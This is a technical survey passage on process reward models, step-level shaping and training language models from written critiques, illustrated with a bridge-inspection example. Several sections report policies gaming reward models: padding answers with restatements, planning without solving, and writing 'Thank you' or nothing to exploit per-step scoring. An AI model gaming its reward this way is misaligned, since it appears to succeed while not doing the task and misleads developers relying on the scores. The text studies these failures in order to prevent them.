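Human labels are expensive, and developers may need new ones as the policy changes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a second language model. It takes a solution up to a given step and finishes it *N* times, and a program checks the resulting answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ against the known answer $a^*$. The step then gets either of two labels:

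$$y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_j=a^*],\qquad y^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if any }a_j=a^*\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions without human marking, using eight continuations for each step. But the labels depend on how well the second model finishes the work. Suppose a step contains a mistake, and each continuation has a 10% chance of fixing it. The chance that at least one of eight succeeds is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%, so the step will usually get a hard label of "good". If the step is correct but the rest of the problem is so difficult that each continuation has the same 10% chance of success, the step will be labelled "bad" 43% of the time.

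Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, found that such errors matter in practice. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, they trained reward models on step labels from three sources: continuations, a large language model that judged each step, and the human annotators of PRM800K. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones. They also measured how often each model picked a correct answer from eight candidates.

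| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking from eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| None (most common answer) | – | – | 66.2% |

Training on human labels worked best for finding errors, although there were fewer of these labels and they covered only MATH problems. On olympiad problems, the model trained on human labels found the first error in 35.7% of faulty solutions, compared with 12.7% for the model trained on continuations. The order was reversed for picking answers, and none of the reward models beat a simple vote at that task.

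Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the fact that best-of-*N* selection is judged only on the final answer. A reward model that tolerates bad reasoning is not penalized when the answer is right. They also found that many existing process reward models gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer, which suggests that these models had partly become outcome reward models. Developers who choose a process reward model by its best-of-*N* results may therefore select one that is poor at scoring individual steps.

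Their remedy was to keep a solution only if the continuations and the judge agreed on where the first error was. A reward model trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Other researchers have addressed particular causes of noise. *SCAN* (2025) traces it mainly to the limitations of the model that writes the continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a judge to detect when a later correction has made a wrong step look good, and reports gains of up to 27 points in F1.

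The newest judges need no step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* rewards its judges only for correctly predicting whether an attempt succeeded. After training on 3,200 mathematics solutions, a judge with 4 billion parameters improved its F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2, above GPT-5.4-Instruct's 79.4. Its accuracy in picking from eight answers rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%, so here too the abilities to find errors and to pick answers were largely separate.

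### Correct steps and useful steps

A human label usually records whether a step is correct, while sampled continuations measure how likely the policy is to succeed after it. The two can disagree in either direction. Suppose the system correctly converts every crack measurement into inches, but the safety limit is in millimetres. The conversion makes a later slip more likely, and the chance of a sound verdict falls from 60% to 40%. Or suppose the system wrongly writes that the crack is 50 mm long. The figure is so inconsistent with the drawings that the system checks all its readings and finds an older, subtler mistake, so the wrong step raises the chance of a sound verdict.

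An engineer who wants to rely on the written reasoning would prefer scores for correctness. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that training should reward usefulness instead, because a policy may need trivial or even incorrect steps on the way to finding a solution. They define a step's reward as the change it makes to the chance of success:

$$A(s_h,a_h)=Q(s_h,a_h)-Q(s_{h-1},a_{h-1}),$$

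where $Q(s_h,a_h)$ is the chance of reaching the right answer after taking step $a_h$ in situation $s_h$. On the bridge, this could give the following credits:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| (Before starting) | 0.5 | – |
| Opens the relevant reports | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Discards a genuine reading | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Restates the task correctly | 0.3 | 0 |
| Checks the sensor's fault log and restores the reading | 0.9 | +0.6 |

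The credits add up to +0.4, the change from 0.5 to 0.9. Restating the task gets no credit, though a labeller would mark it correct. If the developers used the chance of success itself as the reward, the restatement would get 0.3 despite making no progress.

Small changes are hard to measure directly. Distinguishing a chance of 0.5 from one of 0.6 by two standard errors takes about 200 continuations from each point, and *Math-Shepherd* used eight. Setlur and colleagues instead train a model on many partial solutions to predict these values, so each prediction draws on continuations from more than one point.

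The chance of success also depends on who finishes the work. If it is the policy itself, the credits add nothing to outcome training on average, because the policy gradient already estimates the same advantages from final scores. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a different policy, which they call a prover. One way to make a prover is to let the policy try *K* times and keep the best attempt, which raises a chance of *Q* to $1-(1-Q)^K$. Suppose a step raises the policy's own chance from 10% to 20%:

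| Prover | Chance before | Chance after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.34 | 0.59 | +0.25 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.97 | 1.00 | +0.03 |

A step earns the least credit with the strongest prover, because that prover would probably have succeeded without it. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a policy according to a strong prover's chance of success, the policy learned merely to rephrase the question. The rephrasing scored well because the prover could solve the problem from there.

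With suitable provers, Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on a mix of progress and outcome rewards. These models were at least 6 points more accurate than those trained on outcome rewards alone, and learned five to six times as efficiently. Surprisingly, the 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both sizes. After training, the 2-billion-parameter model solved problems within 32 attempts that it could not previously solve in 256. The researchers attribute this to exploration, because a useful step can earn credit even in a failed attempt, whereas outcome training discourages every step in that attempt.

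### Picking an answer versus training a policy

Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, and much of the early evidence for process reward models comes from picking among finished answers. Training a policy against a reward model is a harder test of that model. Suppose the reward model gives a high score to a strange phrase that the policy writes once in a million attempts. The phrase will almost never appear among 256 candidates, so the flaw does little harm when picking the best one. During training, however, a single attempt containing the phrase makes it more likely, and it may soon appear in every answer.

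*Math-Shepherd* compares process and outcome reward models in two uses, choosing among finished solutions and training a model. When the process reward model picked from 256 solutions to each MATH problem by a model with 70 billion parameters, 44.5% of its choices were right, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model. Wang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Mistral-7B, with both kinds of reward, and its accuracy on MATH reached 33.0% with step scores and 31.3% with outcome scores. The two tests used different models, so the gaps of 4.1 and 1.7 points aren't directly comparable, but Setlur and colleagues report that other early attempts at training with automatic step scores also brought gains of only 1% to 2%.

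*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tried process reward models early on and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether it is correct. A learned reward model also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model to keep up complicates the whole process.

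The objection about hacking applies to learned reward models in general. DeepSeek's team also avoided these models when scoring final answers to reasoning problems, and used fixed rules instead. Step scores make the problem worse because they give the policy many more scores to exploit in each attempt. However, judging a step has become easier since early 2025, as the newer results on ProcessBench show.

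Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, offer a reply to most of these objections. Their method, PRIME, needs neither a definition of a step nor step labels. It trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ to predict whether a checker will accept an answer, with the score written in a special form:

$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

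The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits the score into one part per token. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and the second model gives a token a probability of 0.4 where the reference model gives 0.2, that token's reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about +0.035. If the second model gives it 0.1, the reward is about −0.035. The checker already grades every new attempt, so PRIME can use those grades to keep updating the reward model during training, which makes it harder for the policy to keep exploiting the same flaw.

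Cui and colleagues started from a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for outcome rewards alone. Training with outcome rewards alone needed 2.5 times as many samples to reach the same training reward.

PRIME's success may not come from identifying incorrect steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trained an implicit reward model of this kind on 197,000 solutions, and the model's F1 on ProcessBench was only 41.5. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced the underlying method, found that adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* did not improve performance further. The token rewards might help by making updates less noisy, even though they poorly identify the steps a reader would call wrong.

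### How a policy exploits step scores

Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards over time. If a process reward model gives every step a score of 0.9, five steps earn 4.5 and ten steps earn 9.0, so the policy gains by making its answers longer. Taking the minimum gives 0.9 in both cases. The choice matters even more when an attempt contains a bad step:

| How the scores are combined | Five steps at 0.9 | Ten steps at 0.9 | Four at 0.9 and one at 0.2 | The same plus five restatements at 0.9 |
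|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the step scores are summed, the faulty attempt with five restatements scores higher than the sound attempt with five steps. Averaging also rewards the restatements, though less. Multiplying penalises length, and Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their method was slightly biased against solutions with more steps. They also saw a form of padding in an early phase of collecting labels. Labellers chose among alternative next steps, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress.

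In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared summing step scores with taking their minimum during training. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 training steps. The reward model scored passages where the policy planned its approach higher than the attempted solutions, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

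Summing step scores can reward a mistake if good steps follow it. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7, where the negative score marks an error. If the return at each step is the sum of the scores from there on, the returns are 1.9, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.7, so the wrong step still has a positive return. Cheng and colleagues instead give every step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the minimum score, and later steps a return of zero. The returns become −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0. Before the comparison with other attempts, this penalizes the error and every step that led to it.

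This kept training stable for more than 200 steps, but at around step 270 the policy began to exploit the reward model. It learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect whether anything follows, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error to lower it. Taking the minimum also favours short solutions when scores are noisy. If the reward model wrongly gives 5% of good steps a low score, a five-step solution has a 23% chance of containing at least one such step, and a ten-step solution has a 40% chance.

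Cheng and colleagues found that giving the policy known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this exploitation. The averages below cover five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Checked answers only | Step scores, plus answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
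| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores only, the paper reports an average of 49.3, but its five benchmark scores average 48.3. The large gain from combining the rewards on that model comes almost entirely from AMC23, a single contest on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods average between 45 and 46.

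Speed is a clearer benefit. The policy trained with step scores matched the accuracy of the one trained on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps. But these results come from the best saved version of each model, and finding it required problems with known answers. Developers who use step scores because their task has no checkable answer would find it much harder to notice if the policy stopped solving problems.

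Another option is to check steps with a program instead of a learned model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models bring back the weaknesses that checking outcomes had removed, and proposes automatic checks based on the declared types of each operation's inputs and outputs. Such a check could reject a bridge calculation that adds millimetres to inches, but it couldn't determine whether the system had a good reason to discard the sensor reading.

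### Step rewards that preserve the best outcome

Padding is a problem because it changes which behaviour earns the most reward. Potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999, adds rewards to intermediate steps without changing this. Developers choose a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives each situation a value. The policy then receives an extra reward for moving from situation $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$:

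$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, normally 1 for language models. With $\gamma=1$ the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added up, leaving only the last potential minus the first. If developers set the potential to zero once the attempt has ended, the extra rewards always add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the policy does.

In the bridge example, the potential can be the estimated chance of success. The steps earn +0.1, −0.3, 0 and +0.6 as before, and ending the attempt earns 0 − 0.9. An approved assessment also receives its outcome reward of 1, so its final credit is +0.1 and its total is 0.5. A rejected assessment has a final credit of −0.9 and a total of −0.5. Every attempt at this bridge totals 0.5 less than its outcome reward, so the ranking of attempts is unchanged. Padding earns nothing. If the system discarded and restored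 the same reading ten times, the losses and gains would cancel, whereas a scheme that counted gains and ignored losses would reward every repetition.

The final potential must be zero. If the developers left it at 0.9, the policy would gain reward by making its work look promising to the model that estimates the chance of success.

A badly chosen potential can slow training, but it can't change which behaviour is best, so shaping can't correct an error that the outcome score misses. If the engineer approves an assessment with two errors that cancel out as readily as a sound one, the two assessments remain equally good after shaping.

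Other step rewards can do better without sacrificing the outcome. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition. Let *h* be the record of the attempt so far. Let $\mathcal A^*_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the set of next actions that allow the best expected outcome, and $\mathcal A^*_S(h)$ the set that allows the highest total of step rewards from then on. Every policy that maximises the step rewards also maximises the outcome if and only if

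$$\mathcal A^*_S(h)\subseteq \mathcal A^*_{\text{out}}(h)\quad\text{for every } h.$$

Suppose the system can either study some old drawings, which gives it a 90% chance of approval, or polish its summary, which gives it a 60% chance. Polishing takes two steps that score 0.8 each, for a total of 1.6. Studying the drawings takes one step that looks unproductive and another that scores 0.9. If the unproductive-looking step scores 0.3, studying totals 1.2, so polishing gets the higher reward. If it scores 0.7, the totals are equal, and training may settle on either. If it scores 0.8, studying totals 1.7, so the better choice gets the higher reward. The individual scores can be inaccurate as long as the highest total goes to an action with the best outcome.

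The condition allows step rewards to differ between assessments that are equally likely to be approved. A reward for correct steps can therefore be higher for a sound assessment than for one whose errors cancel out. This means step labels can correct such hidden errors without lowering the outcome score.

Hidden and misjudged errors are different because the engineer may prefer the faulty work. To correct them, the step rewards must break the condition that preserves the best-scoring behaviour and favour an assessment she would rate lower. Whether developers should preserve that behaviour depends on whether they trust the outcome score.

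Wu, Wang and Yao tested the effect in a game whose best strategy they could calculate exactly. In the game, a model pays to consult tools before guessing a hidden answer. Models trained on different rewards learned different strategies. Bringing the step rewards closer to the order of preference implied by the outcome also brought the models' choices closer to it.

### A small comparison from 2026

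Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared step and outcome rewards without using a learned reward model, which the model being trained could have exploited. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. For the step reward, a program compared each step of the model's solution with the calculations in a reference solution, and the reward was the share of steps that matched. Solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference incurred a penalty.

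| Reward | Right answers on 1,319 problems | Solutions with valid reasoning, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33.1% | 56% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.4% | – |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.3% | – |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

Step rewards alone, with no separate reward for the final answer, produced the most correct answers. But the comparison favours step rewards, because the program had a full reference solution for every problem, which contains much more information than the final answer.

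However, training on steps alone produced valid reasoning in only 22% of solutions, compared with 40% after training on final answers, although the paper's abstract says that training on steps alone made reasoning more valid. The solutions also differed from the reference length by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6. Palandye and colleagues describe them as wordy, with repeated steps and detours. The mix with 10% of the reward for the final answer avoided most of these problems and lost less than 3 points of accuracy. The reasoning figures are rough because they come from only 45 solutions, but they suggest that steps can match correct calculations without forming a sound argument.

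The training gains reported by Setlur, Cui, Cheng, Palandye and their colleagues all come from models with at most 9 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics. In 2025, Cui and colleagues wrote that the leading models still relied mainly on checked outcomes and had shown no meaningful progress with step rewards. Better scores on ProcessBench wouldn't show whether those models should rely more on step rewards. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a process reward model by what a policy learns from it. For the bridge, that would mean training the system on the step scores and then having engineers check its assessments in full.

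## Telling the model in words what went wrong

A process reward model could give a low score to the step where the system discarded a sensor reading. The score would make similar steps less likely, but it wouldn't include the reason the step was wrong or a better alternative. An engineer could supply both by writing "the next sensor shows the same jump, so check the fault log before dropping this reading".

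In principle, text can hold far more information than a score. In the Microsoft paper *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate that a score from 1 to 10 conveys at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, while a comment of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 could convey up to 17,600 bits. They caution that this is an upper limit, and that the useful information may be much smaller. The engineer's sentence also points to a particular step, which an overall score doesn't. If comments improve training, the gain could therefore come from the extra information or from identifying the step.

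### Comments that train a reward model

Ye and Benton used an expert's comments on finished work to train a reward model. The policy never receives the comments, and its only feedback is still the reward model's score for each whole attempt.

In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for an alignment research proposal. Claude Opus, a stronger model, stood in for the human expert and wrote a long assessment of each piece, followed by a score. The reward model started as a copy of the policy. Every few hundred training steps, Opus commented on the policy's latest work and the reward model learned from the new comments, so it kept up with changes in the policy's writing.

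For comparison, Ye and Benton also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 judgements and raised the expert's rating by 39 points on a 100-point scale for stories and 18 for plans. The percentages below show how much of that improvement each of the other methods achieved with fewer expert judgements.

| Use of the expert's comments | Short stories | Research plans |
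|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 39% |
| Put into the reward model's instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Used to retrain the reward model | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Changing the instructions did not help with research plans, where the reward model was already a fair judge. Retraining worked well on both tasks.

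For short stories only, Ye and Benton also separated the comments from the scores. A reward model trained on the scores alone had as much data as the largest version trained on full assessments, but the policy still over-optimised it within 200 steps of every update. Another was trained on the comments alone. It graded each story with the expert's comments in view, then learned to produce the same grading without them. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as training on comments and scores together, and started from 3,000 judgements instead of 20,000.

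These results suggest that the comments contained most of the useful information. However, the reward model that learned from comments wrote an assessment before giving a score, while the other produced a number directly. Writing the assessment may account for some of the difference in results.

The study covered only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and used a language model as the expert. People's comments may be shorter and less consistent. Even the retrained version that needed the fewest assessments took 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more at each update, which would be a lot of work for a bridge engineer.

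Human comments may also improve the critiques a reward model writes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that reward models trained only on outcomes tended to write superficial, repetitive critiques. Adding natural-language feedback to their training made the critiques more specific.

### Learning from a corrected attempt

A reward model turns comments back into a score before they affect the policy. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses comments more directly. The policy attempts a task, receives a critique and tries again with the critique in its context. The aim is to improve first attempts, because users of the finished model will want a good answer the first time.

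Rewarding both attempts often fails to do this, because the policy can get better at using critiques without changing its first attempts. Song and colleagues instead use a form of self-distillation, in which a model without a hint learns to match what the same model does with one. Let $x_0$ be the original prompt, and $x_1$ the prompt with the first attempt and the critique added. The policy writes a second attempt $y_1$ from $x_1$, but the update changes how likely it is to write $y_1$ from $x_0$:

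$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0),\qquad y_1\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1).$$

The advantage *A* needs a baseline, and the obvious choice is the average reward of the second attempts in the group. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1, and each of *N* second attempts succeeds with probability *p*. All the rewards are the same, and every advantage is zero, with probability $p^N+(1-p)^N$. For a success rate of 95% and groups of eight, this is

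$$0.95^8+0.05^8\approx 0.66.$$

About 66% of groups would give no update, and the share would rise as the critiques improved.

Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first attempts instead. Suppose the engineer approves two of eight bridge assessments, comments on all eight, and then approves all eight revisions. If the baseline is the average reward of the revisions, each revision has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0. With the first-attempt baseline, each has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the policy learns from all of them. The updates disappear only when the first attempts also succeed.

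This update is biased because the second attempts come from a policy that has seen the critique. An unbiased version would multiply each update by the probability of the second attempt without the critique, divided by its probability with it. Over a long answer, that ratio can become extreme. If every token is 1% less likely without the critique, the ratio for 1,000 tokens is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. Song and colleagues leave the ratio out because including it made training unstable, even when they limited its size.

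They also tried training the policy to predict the critique of its own attempt, alongside the usual rewards. This lets the policy learn from failures. If only 1% of attempts succeed, ordinary reinforcement learning provides few successes to learn from, but every attempt has a critique to predict.

The policy in their experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a much larger Qwen model wrote the critiques. The comparison included Feedback Descent, a 2025 method that improves text through pairwise comparisons without changing the model's weights. All scores below are for first attempts, made without a critique. The story scores are out of 10.

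| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, both attempts | Feedback Descent | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 5.5% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 0.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 3.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 41.5% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
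| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.25 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The two new methods outperformed the others on every task, but the gains were much larger on puzzles than in mathematics. Song and colleagues attribute this to the test problems, which were more like the training problems for puzzles than for mathematics. Feedback Descent worked well on stories but had almost no effect on puzzles.

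The content of the critiques mattered. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation worked less well on both tasks they tested. But the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the policy, so some of the improvement may have come from a stronger model's knowledge.

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses second attempts more selectively. Its method, Critique-GRPO, has the model revise its answers only when every first attempt at a problem has failed, which is when the model learns nothing from ordinary GRPO. The method adds some of the revisions to the group, preferring correct ones, and measures every attempt against the average of the combined group.

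After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still failed about 29% of its training questions on all four attempts. When told only that its solutions were incorrect, the model corrected at least one on 7.1% of these questions. Also giving it the right final answer did not help (6.9%). With step-by-step critiques, it corrected at least one solution on 55.4% of the questions.

The benefit was much smaller once the critiques became part of training. Across eight benchmarks, the better of two GRPO versions averaged 42.7%. Critique-GRPO averaged 44.6% when the critique was only the word "incorrect" and 47.1% when it covered the steps. Of that last version's 4.4-point gain over GRPO, only 0.6 points came from the critiques themselves, while 0.7 came from choosing better revisions and 3.1 from giving more weight to unfamiliar wording in the revisions. About 2.2 of those 3.1 points came from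 one contest, AMC23. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that critiques help a model fix an answer than that they help it learn.

### When a comment is wrong or adds nothing

In that test on failed questions, only 60% of the step-by-step critiques were valid. A wrong critique does limited harm if a program checks the revised answer, because a revision that follows bad advice will usually fail the check. But in the version of Critique-GRPO that uses step-by-step critiques, the critic's verdict also determines the reward, so the same mistake can lead the model to a bad revision and then cause that revision to be rewarded.

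The bridge assessment has no such check either. If the engineer wrongly insists that a reading is a sensor fault and approves the revision that drops it, training will reinforce her mistake. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained with critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones.

Feedback from an unskilled critic can be worse than none. *CriticGEC* (2026) tested critics on Chinese grammar correction. Using an ordinary Qwen3-8B model as the critic made the corrections worse, while a critic trained for the task raised the accuracy score from 19.0 to 46.4. That score puts more weight on avoiding false corrections than on finding every error. When the feedback was only "incorrect", the model found slightly more errors but also made many more unnecessary changes.

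A correct comment may be useless if it contains nothing new. *Seq@K* (2026), which measures how well models use feedback over several attempts, compared critics that could see the grading rubric with critics that couldn't. Comments from critics without the rubric led to about as many fixes as trying again with no comments, while comments from critics with the rubric led to many more. In coding, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited from being told only that its program had failed, because it could often work out the reason. With this feedback, its success rate over five attempts was 17 to 26 points higher than with five independent attempts.

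The engineer's comments are therefore most useful when she knows something the system can't easily find out, which is another reason for her to read more than the summary.

Developers can also train the model that writes the comments. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) rewarded this model according to how well another attempt went with its advice. The training used only mathematics problems, but its advice also became more useful in text-based games and in tasks with detailed instructions.

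### Scoring the original attempt again

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduces a method, SDPO, that doesn't need a second attempt. The model reads the feedback *f* and recalculates the probability of each token it has already written. With the feedback it acts as the teacher, and without it as the student. The advantage of each token is

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

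Suppose the policy generated the word "discard" with a probability of 0.6, and the probability falls to 0.1 once the engineer's comment is added to the context. The advantage is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8. The comment doesn't concern the unit conversion, so the tokens there keep roughly the same probabilities and have advantages near zero. A comment on the finished work can therefore become feedback on particular tokens, even if nobody has marked the steps. In one example from the paper, the model had written a function that returned the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The probabilities changed mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range.

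On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming contest problems, the feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The researchers then averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that every token in an attempt got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, which shows that the content of the feedback helped even without token-level advantages. Giving each token its own advantage improved the results further.

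Feedback in words can also help before the model has solved a problem. The paper tested SDPO on nine problems that the model almost never solved in 64 attempts. With a limit of 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling. Keeping the feedback in a growing conversation, without training the model, succeeded in 35.6%.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to use a hint. Its lead over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. On the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. The trend is promising for larger models, but the largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters.

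### When the teacher knows too much

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that SDPO can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. They used it to train models on mathematics, and gave the teacher a full correct solution instead of comments. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest, which was not part of the training, fell by about 40%. GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

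The likely reason is that a model shown the solution doesn't need to express doubt. In a test on 100 problems, seeing the solution cut the average answer from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and words such as "wait" and "maybe" fell from 183 per answer to 9. The student learns to write with the same confidence but doesn't have the solution, so it is less likely to stop and correct itself. Kim and colleagues tested this by penalising such words during GRPO, and performance also fell, though by less.

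The same could happen with the bridge. If the comment states that a reading is genuine, the teacher can keep the reading without opening the fault log. A student that copies this may learn to keep readings without checking them, and so keep faulty ones on the next bridge.

Kim and colleagues also question how far SDPO's coding result generalises, because training and evaluation used the same 131 problems, although the evaluation added hidden tests. In their own experiments, SDPO learned quickly from up to 128 mathematics questions but fell behind GRPO with 512. A short comment may do less harm than a full solution because it reveals much less, and the harm was smaller when the teacher model was given the solution without its detailed reasoning. SDPO's developers also tested the model on three unrelated benchmarks after the coding training. The average score fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO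 and to 41.8 with GRPO.

In the Microsoft paper, Ye and colleagues studied the problem on open-ended tasks. Their "coach" is a model that reads an answer and a rubric, then writes general advice for similar tasks. For a chapter of a travel guide, it might recommend replacing vague praise with concrete sights and smells. The teacher sees this advice, and the policy learns to match the teacher. This training raised Qwen3-8B's score on new requests from 78.1 to 80.0, compared with 79.2 when the policy learned from a judge's marks.

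They checked for losses with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact formatting instructions. When the original model remained the teacher, accuracy fell only slightly, from 83.5% to 83.1%. Replacing the teacher with the latest policy after each pass through the data raised the score on new requests to 80.7 but cut IFEval accuracy to 74.9%. Mixing in general prompts, with the original model as their teacher, raised IFEval accuracy to 79.9%.

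The type of comment also mattered. Ye and colleagues compared several on a smaller model:

| What the policy learned from | Score on new requests | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 64.8 | 68.0% |
| A judge's mark from 1 to 10 | 67.7 | 67.6% |
| One of ten fixed suggestions | 66.3 | 68.5% |
| The rubric, with no comment on the answer | 68.1 | 65.6% |
| The full critique | 67.9 | 64.6% |
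| General advice based on the critique | 68.6 | 68.8% |

The full critique contained more than the advice but gave worse results on both measures. The researchers attribute this to a teacher's tendency to write like a critic just after reading a critique. The rubric alone came within half a point of the best score, which suggests that much of the gain comes from describing what a good answer contains rather than from criticism of a particular one. The differences are small, and a single AI model, GPT-4o, judged the new requests.

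### Hints at the faulty turn

A comment on a whole attempt becomes harder to use as the attempt gets longer. Attempts by Composer, the coding agent made by the code editor company Cursor, can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor's May 2026 post *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to place the comment where the error occurred.

Suppose the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error message "Tool not found", then makes hundreds of valid calls and finishes the job. The mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the turn where the mistake happened, such as a reminder of the available tools. With the hint in its context, the model gives the missing tool a lower probability and a suitable one a higher probability. The model with the hint serves as the teacher, and training moves the model without the hint towards the teacher's probabilities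 for that turn only. The reward for the whole attempt still applies.

Cursor used these hints for behaviour ranging from coding style to communication with users, but the post doesn't report their effect separately. Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so we can't tell from the model's overall improvement how much the hints contributed.

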